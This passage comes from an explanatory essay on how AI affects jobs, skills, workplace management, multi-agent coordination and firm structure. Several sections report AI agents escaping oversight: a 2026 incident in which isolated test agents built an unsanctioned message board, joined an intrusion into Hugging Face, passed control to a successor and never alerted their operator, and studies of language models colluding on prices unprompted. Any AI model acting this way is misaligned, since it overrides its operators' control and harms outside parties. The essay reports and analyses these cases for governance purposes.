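They found no widespread job losses. But between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, and rose by about 10 per cent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as it did in the other occupations (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15 per cent. It arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because more young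 people left or lost their jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused this. They tested several other explanations:

| Explanation | What they found |
|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | The gap remains after controlling for them, and it kept widening long after rates peaked |
| A slump in technology firms | The gap remains without technology firms or computer occupations |
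| Remote work | The gap remains after controlling for it |
| Differences in education | The gap shrinks after controlling for them |
| Trends that began before ChatGPT | Some exist, especially around the pandemic, but exposed occupations had roughly regained their earlier relative position by November 2022 |
| An unusual sample of firms | The gap is larger in these payrolls than in national surveys |

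Education is the hardest factor to interpret. AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that formal education provides, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. Or graduates may be doing badly in recent years for other reasons. The strongest evidence that AI contributes is that employment declines are concentrated in occupations where people use it to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly to support their own work. Interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern.

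A shortage of experts would appear only after a delay. Suppose a firm loses four experts a year, a junior takes five years to become one, and half of the juniors leave before then. The firm has to hire eight juniors a year to replace the experts it loses. If it cuts that to six, its number of experts stays the same for five years, then falls by one each year. Once the firm notices, training more experts takes another five years. It could hire experts from competitors instead, but only if the competitors had kept training them.

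### Ways to replace lost practice

Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that an AI system should sometimes give people tasks it could do itself, so that they keep their skills. The Decoder's *Deepmind suggests AI should occasionally assign humans busywork* describes this as deliberate inefficiency. On the earlier figures for small refund claims, a clerk costs £2 more per claim than the software once mistakes are included, so reserving 2 per cent of the 8,000 weekly claims for clerks would cost an extra £320 a week. The retailer would also get an up-to-date measure of how accurate its clerks are without help. Nobody has yet tested the proposal. Random small claims would be poor practice for disputed ones, so clerks would also need some hard cases. They would have to decide these without seeing the software's answer, and someone would have to tell them afterwards whether they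 were right.

Under rotation, each clerk would instead spend a day every few weeks settling whole claims without the software. Bainbridge similarly suggested a short period of manual control in each shift. The evidence for rotation is indirect. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand control had mostly survived years of automated flight, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. This suggests that rotation should require clerks to work out what happened, not just type the replies.

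Simulation has the most research behind it. *Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education* (Cook et al., 2011) pooled 609 studies and found that, compared with no training, simulation had large effects on knowledge and skills and moderate effects on patient outcomes. A refund desk could cheaply build exercises from old disputes whose facts were later established. But simulation cannot prepare people for failures that nobody has imagined, as Bainbridge pointed out. The comparison with no training also doesn't show that simulation can replace years of real cases.

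Paid apprenticeships address the shortage of first jobs directly, but AI weakens the reason firms offer them. Wolter, Mühlemann and Schweri (2006), in *Why Some Firms Train Apprentices and Many Others Do Not*, found that Swiss firms with apprentices earned more from the apprentices' work, on average, than they spent on them, and that most firms without apprentices would have made a loss by training them. Suppose a trainee costs a retailer £26,000 a year and does routine work worth £22,000, so the net cost of training her is £4,000. If software can do the same work for £6,000, her work is worth only £6,000 to the retailer, and the net cost rises to £20,000. A retailer that expects her to leave once she is qualified has little reason to spend that much. Part of the money would have to come from elsewhere, such as the state, a levy on all firms in the trade, or lower wages for the trainee.

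## Coordination by and among AI systems

The refund software that assigns work coordinates both people, such as the clerks, and other AI systems, such as the courier's agent. When people are managed badly, they get tired, complain or leave, so the firm has some chance of noticing. Badly coordinated AI agents may repeat the same mistake many times without showing any such signs of trouble.

### Software as a manager

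Algorithmic management means using software for part of a manager's work, such as assigning tasks, setting schedules and pace, or rating performance. It predates today's AI agents. Ride-hailing firms have used it to match drivers with passengers for more than a decade. *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (2025), an OECD survey of more than 6,000 managers in six countries, found such tools at about 90 per cent of firms in the United States and 40 per cent in Japan. Most managers thought the tools improved their decisions, but many worried that nobody was clearly accountable for the results, that they could not follow the software's logic and that workers' health was not protected.

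Workers do not necessarily mind taking assignments from a machine. Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, ran a 15-day experiment in an Alibaba warehouse. Half of the workers got their lists of goods to collect from a machine and half from a person. The machine group considered the process fairer and worked about 16 to 18 per cent more efficiently. Because both groups' lists followed the same rule, the experiment isolates the effect of who appears to assign the work, but it does not show what happens when software also raises the pace.

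The evidence on surveillance and pace is less favourable. A meta-analysis by Ravid and colleagues (2022), covering 94 samples and more than 23,000 workers, found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance and some evidence that it increased stress. A US Senate committee reported in 2024 that Amazon's warehouses, which track workers' speed closely, recorded over 30 per cent more injuries in 2023 than the industry average. Amazon disputes the committee's conclusions, and a comparison between firms cannot separate the effect of the software from differences in the work or in how firms record injuries.

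Software that both assigns and rates work can also mislead managers. Suppose it sends torn-jacket disputes to the clerk who handles them best. Each takes her 12 minutes, against three for an ordinary claim, so her hourly count falls from 20 to five. If the software ranks clerks by claims per hour, she comes last, even though she is the desk's best clerk. A human supervisor who had given her the hard claims would know why, but a manager who sees only the ranking might not.

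### Software as a mediator

Coordinating people also means settling disagreements, and researchers at Google DeepMind built a system for this called the "Habermas Machine", after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*. It works in four steps:

1. Each member of a small group, typically five people, writes an opinion on a question of public policy.
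2. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's shared view.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner.
4. The members criticise the winning draft, and the system uses their criticisms to produce a revised statement in the same way.

The studies involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, a modest lead, and groups were less divided after using the machine. The researchers found similar results in an online citizens' assembly whose members they chose to represent the British population. However, the human mediators were other participants with a financial incentive to do well, not professionals. The machine also did not check whether participants' opinions rested on true claims.

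Konya and colleagues (2025) tried related methods outside the laboratory, in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders*. About 138 people took part between April and July 2024, and they produced joint statements that at least 84 per cent of participants on each side supported. But the participants already worked for peace, and the study had no comparison group. The final statements were not binding in either project. If a works council used such a system to agree on a rota, members would have more reason to misstate their opinions, and whoever configured the drafting model would influence which compromises the council saw.

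### Three ways to organise a group of agents

Developers mostly choose among three arrangements for coordination between AI agents. The agents might, for example, handle a £400 claim for a damaged coat, which requires the warehouse's record, the courier's scan and the retailer's policy.

A central orchestrator is an agent that reads the claim, divides up the work, sends each part to another agent and combines the answers. It therefore sees the whole claim and can compare the answers before anything reaches the customer. But it sees only what the other agents report of their work, so a detail the courier agent leaves out of its summary is missing from the decision. Every claim also has to wait for the orchestrator, which can plan badly if it does not know what the other agents' tools can do.

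Agents can coordinate by bidding for turns instead of relying on an orchestrator. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes a bidding system that Harvard researchers tested with groups of 10 to 17 agents. At each stage of a task, every agent estimates whether it can help and bids virtual money for the next turn. Agents whose actions help complete the task earn money and so get more turns, while those that keep taking useless actions lose money and may drop out. With practice, one group's accuracy on maths problems rose from 15.9 to 57 per cent, compared with 51.9 per cent for a single agent built on the same language model. The researchers have not yet compared the two using equal amounts of computing.

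A market can also be a cheap substitute for a better model. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), agents built on a small Gemini model closed 82 per cent of the accuracy gap between one such agent and a much stronger Gemini model, at about a tenth of the stronger model's cost. However, prices are only as reliable as the score that decides which agents get paid. If the refund desk paid its agents whenever a claim closed, the agents that closed claims fastest would earn the most, even if they misjudged whether the coat was damaged.

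Agents that work as peers in a shared workspace coordinate without a boss or prices. Each agent looks at a common list, claims a task, locks it so no other agent takes it, does the work and updates the list. Cursor, which makes coding software, first coordinated its agents this way. According to the software vendor ZenML, agents held locks too long or failed to release them, and even locks that worked properly slowed the group. Fortune (2026) reports that Cursor then moved to a hierarchy of planners, workers and judges. Lin says in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of the company's agents wrote over a million lines of code for a single project.

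Peers can still complete large projects when the work divides well. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. They produced 100,000 lines in nearly 2,000 sessions for $20,000, and the compiler could build the Linux operating system's kernel. Lecture slides from UT Austin report that its programs ran slower than those an established compiler produces with its optimisations switched off, and that a single unfinished part can hold up all 16 agents.

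### Do groups beat single agents?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of group across 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. Groups and single agents had the same total number of steps. The table shows average scores, in per cent, for five of the six sets of tasks.

| Task | One agent | Orchestrated group | Group of peers |
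|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | 60.9 |
| Web research | 31.8 | 31.9 | 34.7 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| Fixing software faults | 52.2 | 50.6 | 49.4 |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8 | 28.2 | 33.2 |

Across all tasks and types of group, the average effect was close to zero (−0.3 per cent). The large differences between tasks came from how well the work could be divided. In financial analysis, three agents could separately study a company's news, its official filings and its operations. In Minecraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object in three turns. The orchestrated group gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, though both were already visible, and used up its budget on messages.

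Kim and colleagues also proposed, as a rule of thumb, that a group helps when a single agent succeeds less than about 45 per cent of the time and hurts above that. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on work much closer to a refund desk. They ran about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. In the group version, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent looked up and changed records, and a third advised on policy.

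The group of agents did worse than the single agent by 28 percentage points on average (95 per cent confidence interval 12 to 44), even in the two cases where the 45 per cent rule predicted a gain. Without a spending cap, the group at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The extra agents also did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to customers' records, and preventing those changes is the main reason a retailer would want a policy adviser.

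Part of the loss was due to the group's poor design. The orchestrator planned without seeing the descriptions of the second agent's tools, and about three-quarters of its orders to change a record were not carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi had promised in advance to fix such a fault and rerun the study, but they did not repeat the full test. Replacing the model that played the customer also turned one tie into a 10-point win for the group. The study is good evidence against adding agents by default, but weaker evidence about what a well-designed group could do.

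Other comparisons favour groups unfairly because a group gets more attempts. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) audited nine studies and found that groups scored 4.2 points lower on average than single agents that could also make several attempts or use a similar budget. In one example, from work by Choi and colleagues, one agent answered 67.0 per cent of questions correctly on average, and five agents that debated got 71.5 per cent. But a simple vote among the same five agents before the debate got 74.7 per cent, so the debate looked useful only because the usual comparison was with one agent's single answer.

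Debate is also expensive, since every agent has to read what the others wrote. If K agents debate for T rounds, and a fraction r of the tokens in a single call is the answer itself, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that the debate costs as much as this many separate answers:

KT + (T − 1)·K(K − 1)·r

With five agents, two rounds and answers as long as the question (r = ½), that comes to 20 separate answers.

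His model also shows how discussion can make a good group worse. Suppose one round of debate corrects 30 per cent of the agents that were wrong and misleads 20 per cent of those that were right. Accuracy then moves towards 60 per cent (0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.2)), whether it starts higher or lower. After one round, a starting accuracy of 50 per cent rises to 55, and one of 70 falls to 65. The model assumes that these chances stay the same however many agents agree, which is unlikely, but it explains why debate may help weak agents and harm strong ones.

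Agents that all have the same information cannot give each other anything new, though discussion may help them use it better. The case for a group is stronger when each agent has information the others lack. Even then, pooling can fail. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave each agent part of the evidence and found that agents running on an open-weight model scored below chance on a four-way choice after debating. Pooling may still be the only option. For example, if a courier will not give a retailer's refund software access to its database, the two companies' agents have to communicate.

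### Failures that appear only in groups

Adding more agents does little to fix mistakes that they share. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, then averaging the scores of n agents gives about as much information as this number of independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The nine language models in Kohli's study were equivalent to about two independent voters, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.44. At that correlation, even a thousand agents would be equivalent to fewer than 2.3 independent voters. Many groups are less varied than Kohli's. All the bidders in *Economy of Minds* (2026), the paper behind the Harvard system, run on one model and differ only in their instructions.

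Each agent can also do its own job while no one is responsible for the overall result. Suppose a retailer's refund agent will not pay until the courier accepts fault, and the courier's agent will not accept fault until the retailer has paid. Both agents follow their own company's policy and neither log shows an error, but the customer never gets the refund. Referring claims to a named person if they are still stuck after a deadline would solve this, but both companies have to agree to it first.

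Agents may also settle on arrangements that nobody authorised. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices in a simulated market. The models kept prices above the competitive level although nobody had told them to collude. The refund agent and the courier's agent could likewise start splitting every disputed loss equally because this closes claims quickly. The two companies would then in effect have a commercial agreement that no manager had seen.

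The largest known case took place in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. They were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 took part in an intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agent that created the board passed its accumulated work to a successor with a larger computing budget. The successor assigned jobs to the others, and the group developed its own management rules.

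OpenAI had thus planned for agents that worked separately, but they formed an organisation with a division of labour and a way to replace its leader. Some of its internal controls worked. When one agent proposed emailing a real person, another vetoed the idea and the first complied. But only a handful of agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did, so a company should not count on agents to report one another. These findings call for caution because the outside investigators had only six days and examined a small part of the record. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident.

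### When agents belong to different organisations

OpenAI could at least stop every agent, because it ran all of them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, treat this as the crucial difference between settings. They distinguish three levels of common governance:

| Setting | Who sets the rules | Example at the refund desk |
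|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs every agent | The retailer's refund and warehouse agents |
| Federated | Several organisations agree on rules for a shared environment | Retailers' and couriers' agents on a joint claims platform |
| Open | No central authority | Customers' own agents, which may use any model |

A retailer can redesign or halt its own agents overnight. On a joint platform, it can limit what its refund agent accepts, but it needs the other members' consent to change how a courier's agent behaves or to see that agent's records. In the open setting, it may not know who runs the agent filing a claim. The retailer's own permissions and spending limits still protect it there, but they cannot fix a fault in how the agents interact. Reid and colleagues therefore advise organisations to work out which setting a system belongs to before deciding whether to deploy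 it.

### Törnberg's seven principles

Törnberg asks what rules a lasting population of agents would need and draws his answers from research on how human communities share resources and produce knowledge. His running example is a scientific journal in which AI agents write, review and edit papers.

| Principle | Rule for the journal | Risk to test for |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal contribution | Operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others | Shallow reviews written to earn credits |
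| Accountable authority open to challenge | Editors keep their role only while they perform well, and independent appeals can overturn them | Established editors entrench themselves |
| Separate functions | One process checks whether a paper is sound, and another decides how much attention it deserves | The two processes become hard to coordinate |
| Independent perspectives | Reviewers come from different operators and model families, and record their views before seeing anyone else's | Shared findings spread early mistakes |
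| Criticism and correction | The journal rewards replication and links corrections to later papers that rely on the disputed finding | Too many challenges, or tactical ones |
| Human direction | People set goals and acceptable risks, while agents choose methods | Agents pursue what is measured and miss the unexpected |
| Learning and adaptation | People compare rules by experiment and revise them | Rules that work alone fail in combination |

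Most of these rules would suit a human journal too, but they are easier to test with AI agents. Törnberg proposes giving populations of agents the same models, tasks and resources, and changing only the rules. Reviewing might be compulsory in one population and voluntary in another, or reviewers might judge separately in one and confer in the other. Researchers would plant known errors in manuscripts to see how many each population catches. They would separately measure whether the agents keep to authorised goals and resist unauthorised coordination, because a rule could improve the science while weakening control over the agents.

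Törnberg runs a journal of this kind, MoltJournal, which implements several of the principles, but he offers it as an illustration and reports no results from it. The sixth principle would also be hard to test this way, because an experiment can show whether agents follow the goals people set but not whether those people had the right to set them.

### Reputation, sanctions and shared norms

Human institutions rely on reputation to predict how people will behave and to give them a reason to behave well. If one copy of the refund software settles 10,000 claims accurately, its record is good evidence about every identical copy doing the same work. One clerk's record is never such good evidence about another clerk. But the software has no career to protect, so a good record gives it no obvious reason to keep behaving well. This is another reason to hold the operator responsible, as Törnberg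 proposes, since the operator can lose customers.

Sanctions raise a similar difficulty, because fines and dismissals deter people who care about money or their jobs, and an agent may show no such concern for itself. In the Hugging Face incident, agents near the end of their runs took on experiments to help the others, even though doing so would ruin their own chances of success. Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote on X that this focus on the collective was among the most striking findings, Mother Jones reports. Threatening such agents individually would probably do little to deter them.

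Sanctions can work without deterrence, however. The Harvard market removes agents that keep losing money, which improves the group whether or not any agent tries to avoid removal. There is also some evidence that agents adjust to enforced penalties. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which language models could collude. Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of runs without governance and in 5.6 per cent when a separate system detected coordination and imposed penalties. A written ban in the agents' instructions made no reliable difference. The agents' task was to make a profit in the simulated market, so the result may not extend to agents with other goals.

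Agents seem to need the least help with developing shared norms. The agents on OpenAI's message board developed conventions quickly and often followed them, but the conventions served the group's own project. Restarting individual agents might not have ended these conventions, because the board's founder had already handed its work to a successor. A new agent that can read the old messages can pick up the old rules. To start fresh, an operator therefore has to restart the agents and also clear or quarantine the shared files, after saving a copy for investigators.

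## Hierarchy, firm size and the concentration of authority

Cheaper coordination can change how large a firm becomes and who makes decisions inside it. A retailer with ten branches could use AI to run all of them from head office, or to buy refund handling, deliveries and stock planning from outside specialists and shrink to a handful of staff. Economists disagree about which outcome is more likely, and much of the disagreement is about what managers at head office can know.

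### Hayek's case for local decisions

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no planning board could ever have enough information to run an economy efficiently. He was replying to some economists who had argued in the 1930s that a board with enough information could do so. Much of what people know is specific to a time and place, such as which lorry is returning half empty or which shop has stock to spare. The people who have this knowledge can use it only if they make the decisions that depend on it.

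Reports do not give the centre the local knowledge it needs, because statistics lump together items that differ in location and quality. Head office may see 40 returned coats marked "damaged", while the branch manager knows that rain got into one delivery van. Hayek therefore wanted the people closest to the circumstances to make the final decisions, using market prices to learn what they needed to know about the rest of the economy.

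### How AI could move control to the centre

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens Hayek's case. Their model has a headquarters and several local managers, as in a café chain. Each café has a physical asset (the shop and its ovens) and an information asset (what the manager knows about local customers), and the first is useless without the second. No contract can cover every situation, so whoever owns an asset decides how to use it in the situations the contract leaves out.

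The parties first agree on who will own the assets. Each then makes an effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they share the income according to what each party adds, averaged over every order in which the group could have formed. Ownership affects effort because a manager who owns her café can still earn a living if talks with headquarters break down, so she keeps more of the benefit of her effort.

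Suppose first that the manager cannot pass her knowledge on to anyone else. If headquarters owns her ovens, it gains nothing and she loses her fallback. Joint income is therefore higher when she owns them, as Hayek concluded.

If AI can record her knowledge and pass it on, headquarters can own both assets and coordinate the cafés. Let λ be the factor by which effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs the cafés together. Let α, between 0 and 1, be the productivity of a manager's effort when she works alone, as a share of its productivity when she works with headquarters. With two managers, central ownership is better whenever

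λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters may be unable to handle all the information it receives, however. If there are N managers and headquarters can process only K of their assets, the condition becomes

λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α(N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

AI can thus shift control to the centre through two channels: by making local knowledge transferable and by raising K.

Take the retailer with ten branches, and suppose that α is 0.2 and λ is 1.8.

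| Situation | λ needed for central ownership | Is 1.8 enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Local knowledge cannot be transferred | No value is enough | No |
| Transferable, and headquarters can process 4 branches | 3.11 | No |
| Transferable, and headquarters can process 7 branches | 1.78 | Yes |
| Transferable, and headquarters can process all 10 | 1.24 | Yes |

The only change from the second row to the third is that headquarters can process more of what the branches know. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a "no" in the second row does not prove that local ownership is better.

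The formula also compares owning every branch with owning none, whereas a real retailer could centralise the four branches it can handle and leave the others alone. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, the slides for a workshop talk, describe this more gradual shift. (The slides list OpenAI among Hitzig's affiliations.)

A more serious limitation is that the model has only one round. It ends once headquarters has collected the manager's knowledge, but the neighbourhood keeps changing, and someone has to notice those changes. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that local decision-making may have an advantage in periods of turbulence or innovation.

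### Cookies, supermarkets and other early evidence

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers. In their clearest example of lost autonomy, from the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies built a system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan," said its co-founder, Debbi Fields. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store would stock.

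Large firms have gained market share. The four largest American retailers had less than 15 per cent of sales in the 1970s and have over 40 per cent now. Across the private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology have grown much more in sales than in staff.

Almost all of this happened before current AI, so it is evidence about earlier computers and networks. It still supports the idea that moving information to the centre can move decisions there too. But industries also become concentrated through mergers, weak competition enforcement and cheap imports, and market shares do not measure how much a shop manager is allowed to decide.

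### Knowledge can also move outwards

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to the chapter, Goldfarb points out that headquarters also has knowledge that is hard to transfer. In a franchise, many local decisions already follow a manual, while the franchisor has the expertise in marketing and supply chains. If AI makes that expertise available to everyone, a café owner can forecast demand and manage stock without a franchisor. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention this possibility, but expect the benefits of coordination to favour centralisation when the cafés' decisions depend heavily on one another.

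Goldfarb also expects AI to let one person do work that used to need a department. He cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which individuals with AI matched teams without it on an innovation task. He expects the technology to spread quickly, as personal computers and the internet did. By late 2024, 40 per cent of American adults under 65 were using generative AI.

His argument depends on access, so it is strongest if several developers compete and some release models that anyone can run, and weaker if one company can set the terms. He does not assume that decentralisation would be good, since the same tools could help people mount cyberattacks or spread misinformation.

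Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list further conditions that favour local decisions:

- the decision depends on signals that are hard to record, such as a customer's expression
- the situation is rare, so a model has seen few examples
- a reply from the centre would arrive too late (a signal to Mars and back takes at least four minutes)
- the law limits mergers or the pooling of data, or requires a licensed professional to decide
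- people want a human they can deal with

They expect the first two to matter less as AI improves. Hitzig concedes in her slides that such limits exist but dismisses objections based on them as disputing the premise of a workshop on transformative AI. That is fair for a thought experiment, but a retailer choosing software this year does not have to accept the premise.

Goldfarb's example of online marketplaces shows a problem with the whole debate, which is that how centralised a market looks depends on what is measured. Millions of small sellers on Amazon choose their own products and prices, but Amazon decides how its search ranks those products and what fees the sellers pay. An economist would therefore find decentralisation by counting firms but centralisation by looking at who can change the rules.

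### Who handles the hard problems

Garicano's theory of knowledge hierarchies, the source of the earlier formula for a manager's span of control, also explains why firms have layers. Experts are scarce, so having them solve easy problems wastes their time.

Ide and Talamàs (2025) add AI to this theory in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. They use the term "solvers" for the people who take on problems that workers cannot solve.

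The effects of AI depend on how much it knows and on whether it can do work itself or only give advice:

| Type of AI | What happens to human work | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Does work itself, with a routine worker's knowledge | Some workers move up to hard problems | The most knowledgeable people. The least knowledgeable lose if the AI is weak enough |
| Does work itself, with a solver's knowledge | Some solvers move down to routine work | Both the least and the most knowledgeable |
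| Only gives advice | The least knowledgeable workers take their questions to AI | Mainly the least knowledgeable |

An AI that works by itself competes directly with people who have the same level of knowledge, so they always lose. Total output is higher when AI can work by itself, but the least knowledgeable people are better off with AI that only advises. A government that restricts AI autonomy to protect them would give up some output.

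These results help reconcile studies that seem to conflict. In one, customer-support software helped newer staff most, but it only suggested replies, which makes it an adviser. In another, cited by Ide and Talamàs, Berger and colleagues found that job advertisements fell for entry-level office roles and rose for senior ones after ChatGPT appeared. This pattern fits an AI that does routine work itself.

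The model leaves out two problems that matter a great deal at a refund desk. It treats people's knowledge as fixed, so a worker whom AI displaces can move up if she already knows enough. In practice, she may have needed the routine work that AI took over to gain that knowledge. The model also assumes that AI workers recognise when they cannot solve a problem and ask for help, whereas real systems are sometimes confidently wrong. Finally, the model rules out unemployment by assuming that there is more work than people and machines can do. When Ide and Talamàs drop this assumption, everyone less knowledgeable than the AI loses their job.

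Theorists disagree on whether AI will flatten hierarchies. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) derives fewer layers of management and wider spans of control, though the wider spans follow largely from having fewer layers. If a firm with 1,000 workers and three levels of managers cuts one level and keeps its workers, its average span has to rise from 10 to about 32. In *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), automating workers' tasks can narrow spans at first and widen them only later.

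*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) predicts that spans of control will widen and then level off if each subordinate still requires some review time. For example, a manager with 30 hours a week can manage ten clerks if each needs two hours of routine supervision and one hour on decisions that only she can make. If AI takes over all the routine supervision, she can manage 30 clerks, but no more than that while each still needs an hour of her time.

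### Why firms might break up instead

Coase argued that firms exist because buying on the market has costs, which implies that firms should shrink if AI lowers those costs. Klein and Wieczorek (2026) develop this idea in *The Headless Firm*, where they imagine an arrangement shaped like an hourglass. At the top, an interface turns a person's request into a plan. At the bottom, specialised agents from many companies compete to carry it out. A narrow layer of shared technical standards connects the two.

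The standards matter because they reduce the number of connections someone must maintain. If 20 specialists each need a separate connection to every other, there are 190 connections, and a twenty-first specialist adds 20 more. If each connects once to a shared standard, there are only 20, and a twenty-first specialist adds one.

Somebody still has to check the work. For a task that involves k specialists, Klein and Wieczorek write the cost of checking as

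b·k^γ + d·q·k²

The first part is the cost of checking each specialist's work with reusable tests, which grows slowly with the number of specialists if γ is below 1. The second is the cost of making sure that the specialists' results agree, where q is the share of specialists whose results must match. If b and d are £1, γ is 0.5 and no results have to match, checking costs £2 with four specialists and £3 with nine. If q is instead a quarter, it costs £6 with four and about £23 with nine.

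A retailer could outsource product descriptions to many specialists more easily than refunds, because for each refund the payment, the stock record and the courier's claim all have to agree. The retailer may also have to answer for its suppliers' mistakes, which further limits how much it can outsource.

Klein and Wieczorek expect large firms to break up in fields where knowledge changes quickly, such as law and software, because a specialist can spread the cost of keeping up across hundreds of clients. In more stable fields, such as logistics and manufacturing, they expect AI to help large firms grow. They also describe how control could return to the centre if the company that runs the shared layer took over identity checks, rankings and prices, and became a gatekeeper.

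The paper assumes that γ is below 1 without testing this on data. Its authors founded Mantix, a company that builds infrastructure for such arrangements. Their forecast is closer to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's than it looks, because it includes a few enormous coordinating companies alongside the many small specialists.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes forces that could make firms smaller or larger. AI agents can cut the cost of searching for products and comparing prices, which makes markets work better. But many limits on a firm's size come from human weaknesses, such as slow communication and a dislike of work, that AI agents may not share. A large firm's agents could also generate data that improves every copy of them. In Yang and Shi's customer-service experiment, however, a group of agents did worse than a single agent, which suggests that coordination among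 agents is not yet easy.

Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which falling coordination costs have little effect at first, then suddenly shift the economy from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries. If the model is right, several years of stable market shares would be weak evidence against future concentration.

### What would distinguish the two predictions

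Headcount is a poor guide, because a firm that automates its work can employ fewer people while taking a larger share of sales. Other measurements would be more useful:

| Measurement | If control moves to the centre | If firms break up |
|---|---|---|
| Largest firms' share of sales | Rises | Falls in fast-changing fields |
| Work bought from outside firms | Falls as firms absorb suppliers | Rises |
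| Local managers' power over prices, stock and refunds | Shrinks | Independent specialists make more of these decisions |
| Cost of connecting one more supplier | Grows with the number already connected | Stays about the same |
| Coordination cost per task as suppliers are added | Rises | Stays about the same |

Researchers would also have to record who can change the terms of any shared platform, since a few companies could control one under either prediction. Within firms, the best evidence would come from tracking which decisions managers of comparable branches can make before and after their branches adopt AI.

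Current data mostly cover which companies adopt AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) finds that the top 5 per cent of public companies by revenue were 9.8 percentage points more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise. But among the companies that adopted it, larger ones used it less per employee. The data exclude small private firms, where any break-up of firms into specialists would be easiest to see.

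*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) uses companies' regulatory filings to separate real use from publicity. In 2025, 11 per cent of these large American firms had built AI deeply into their business processes, and two-thirds of those adopters were technology companies. Adoption was higher in firms with more employees, but only among technology companies. The paper found no difference in productivity between adopters and other firms.

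The OECD has come closest to a direct test. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of research on AI use, reports that the OECD found no link between adopting non-generative AI and rising market power. But where a few firms held most of the AI patents, sales were more concentrated and firms' mark-ups over cost grew faster. This suggests that developing AI may concentrate markets more than using it does, though the evidence is correlational and doesn't show what effect generative AI will have. None of these studies measures how much local managers can decide, so the central claim about authority remains untested.

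### Who controls the model, the data and the instructions

A retailer does not have to wait for economists to settle this. If its ten branches all use the same refund software, authority depends on who controls three things, and the retailer can give them to different people. One possible division is:

| Control over | Decides | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Which version runs and when it changes | Head office, after a trial at one branch |
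| The data | Which local facts the software uses and who else can see them | Each branch, with head office access for stated purposes |
| The instructions | Spending limits, fraud checks and the meaning of "reasonable wear" | Head office for limits and fraud checks, branches for matters that vary locally |

Unless the organisation chooses otherwise, all three will probably go to whoever administers the software. A branch manager may then keep her title and her power to approve refunds while someone at head office rewrites the definition that determines most refunds.

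Central control also lets a faulty change reach all ten branches at once. If the retailer tries the change first at one branch of average size, the fault causes about a tenth as many mistakes.

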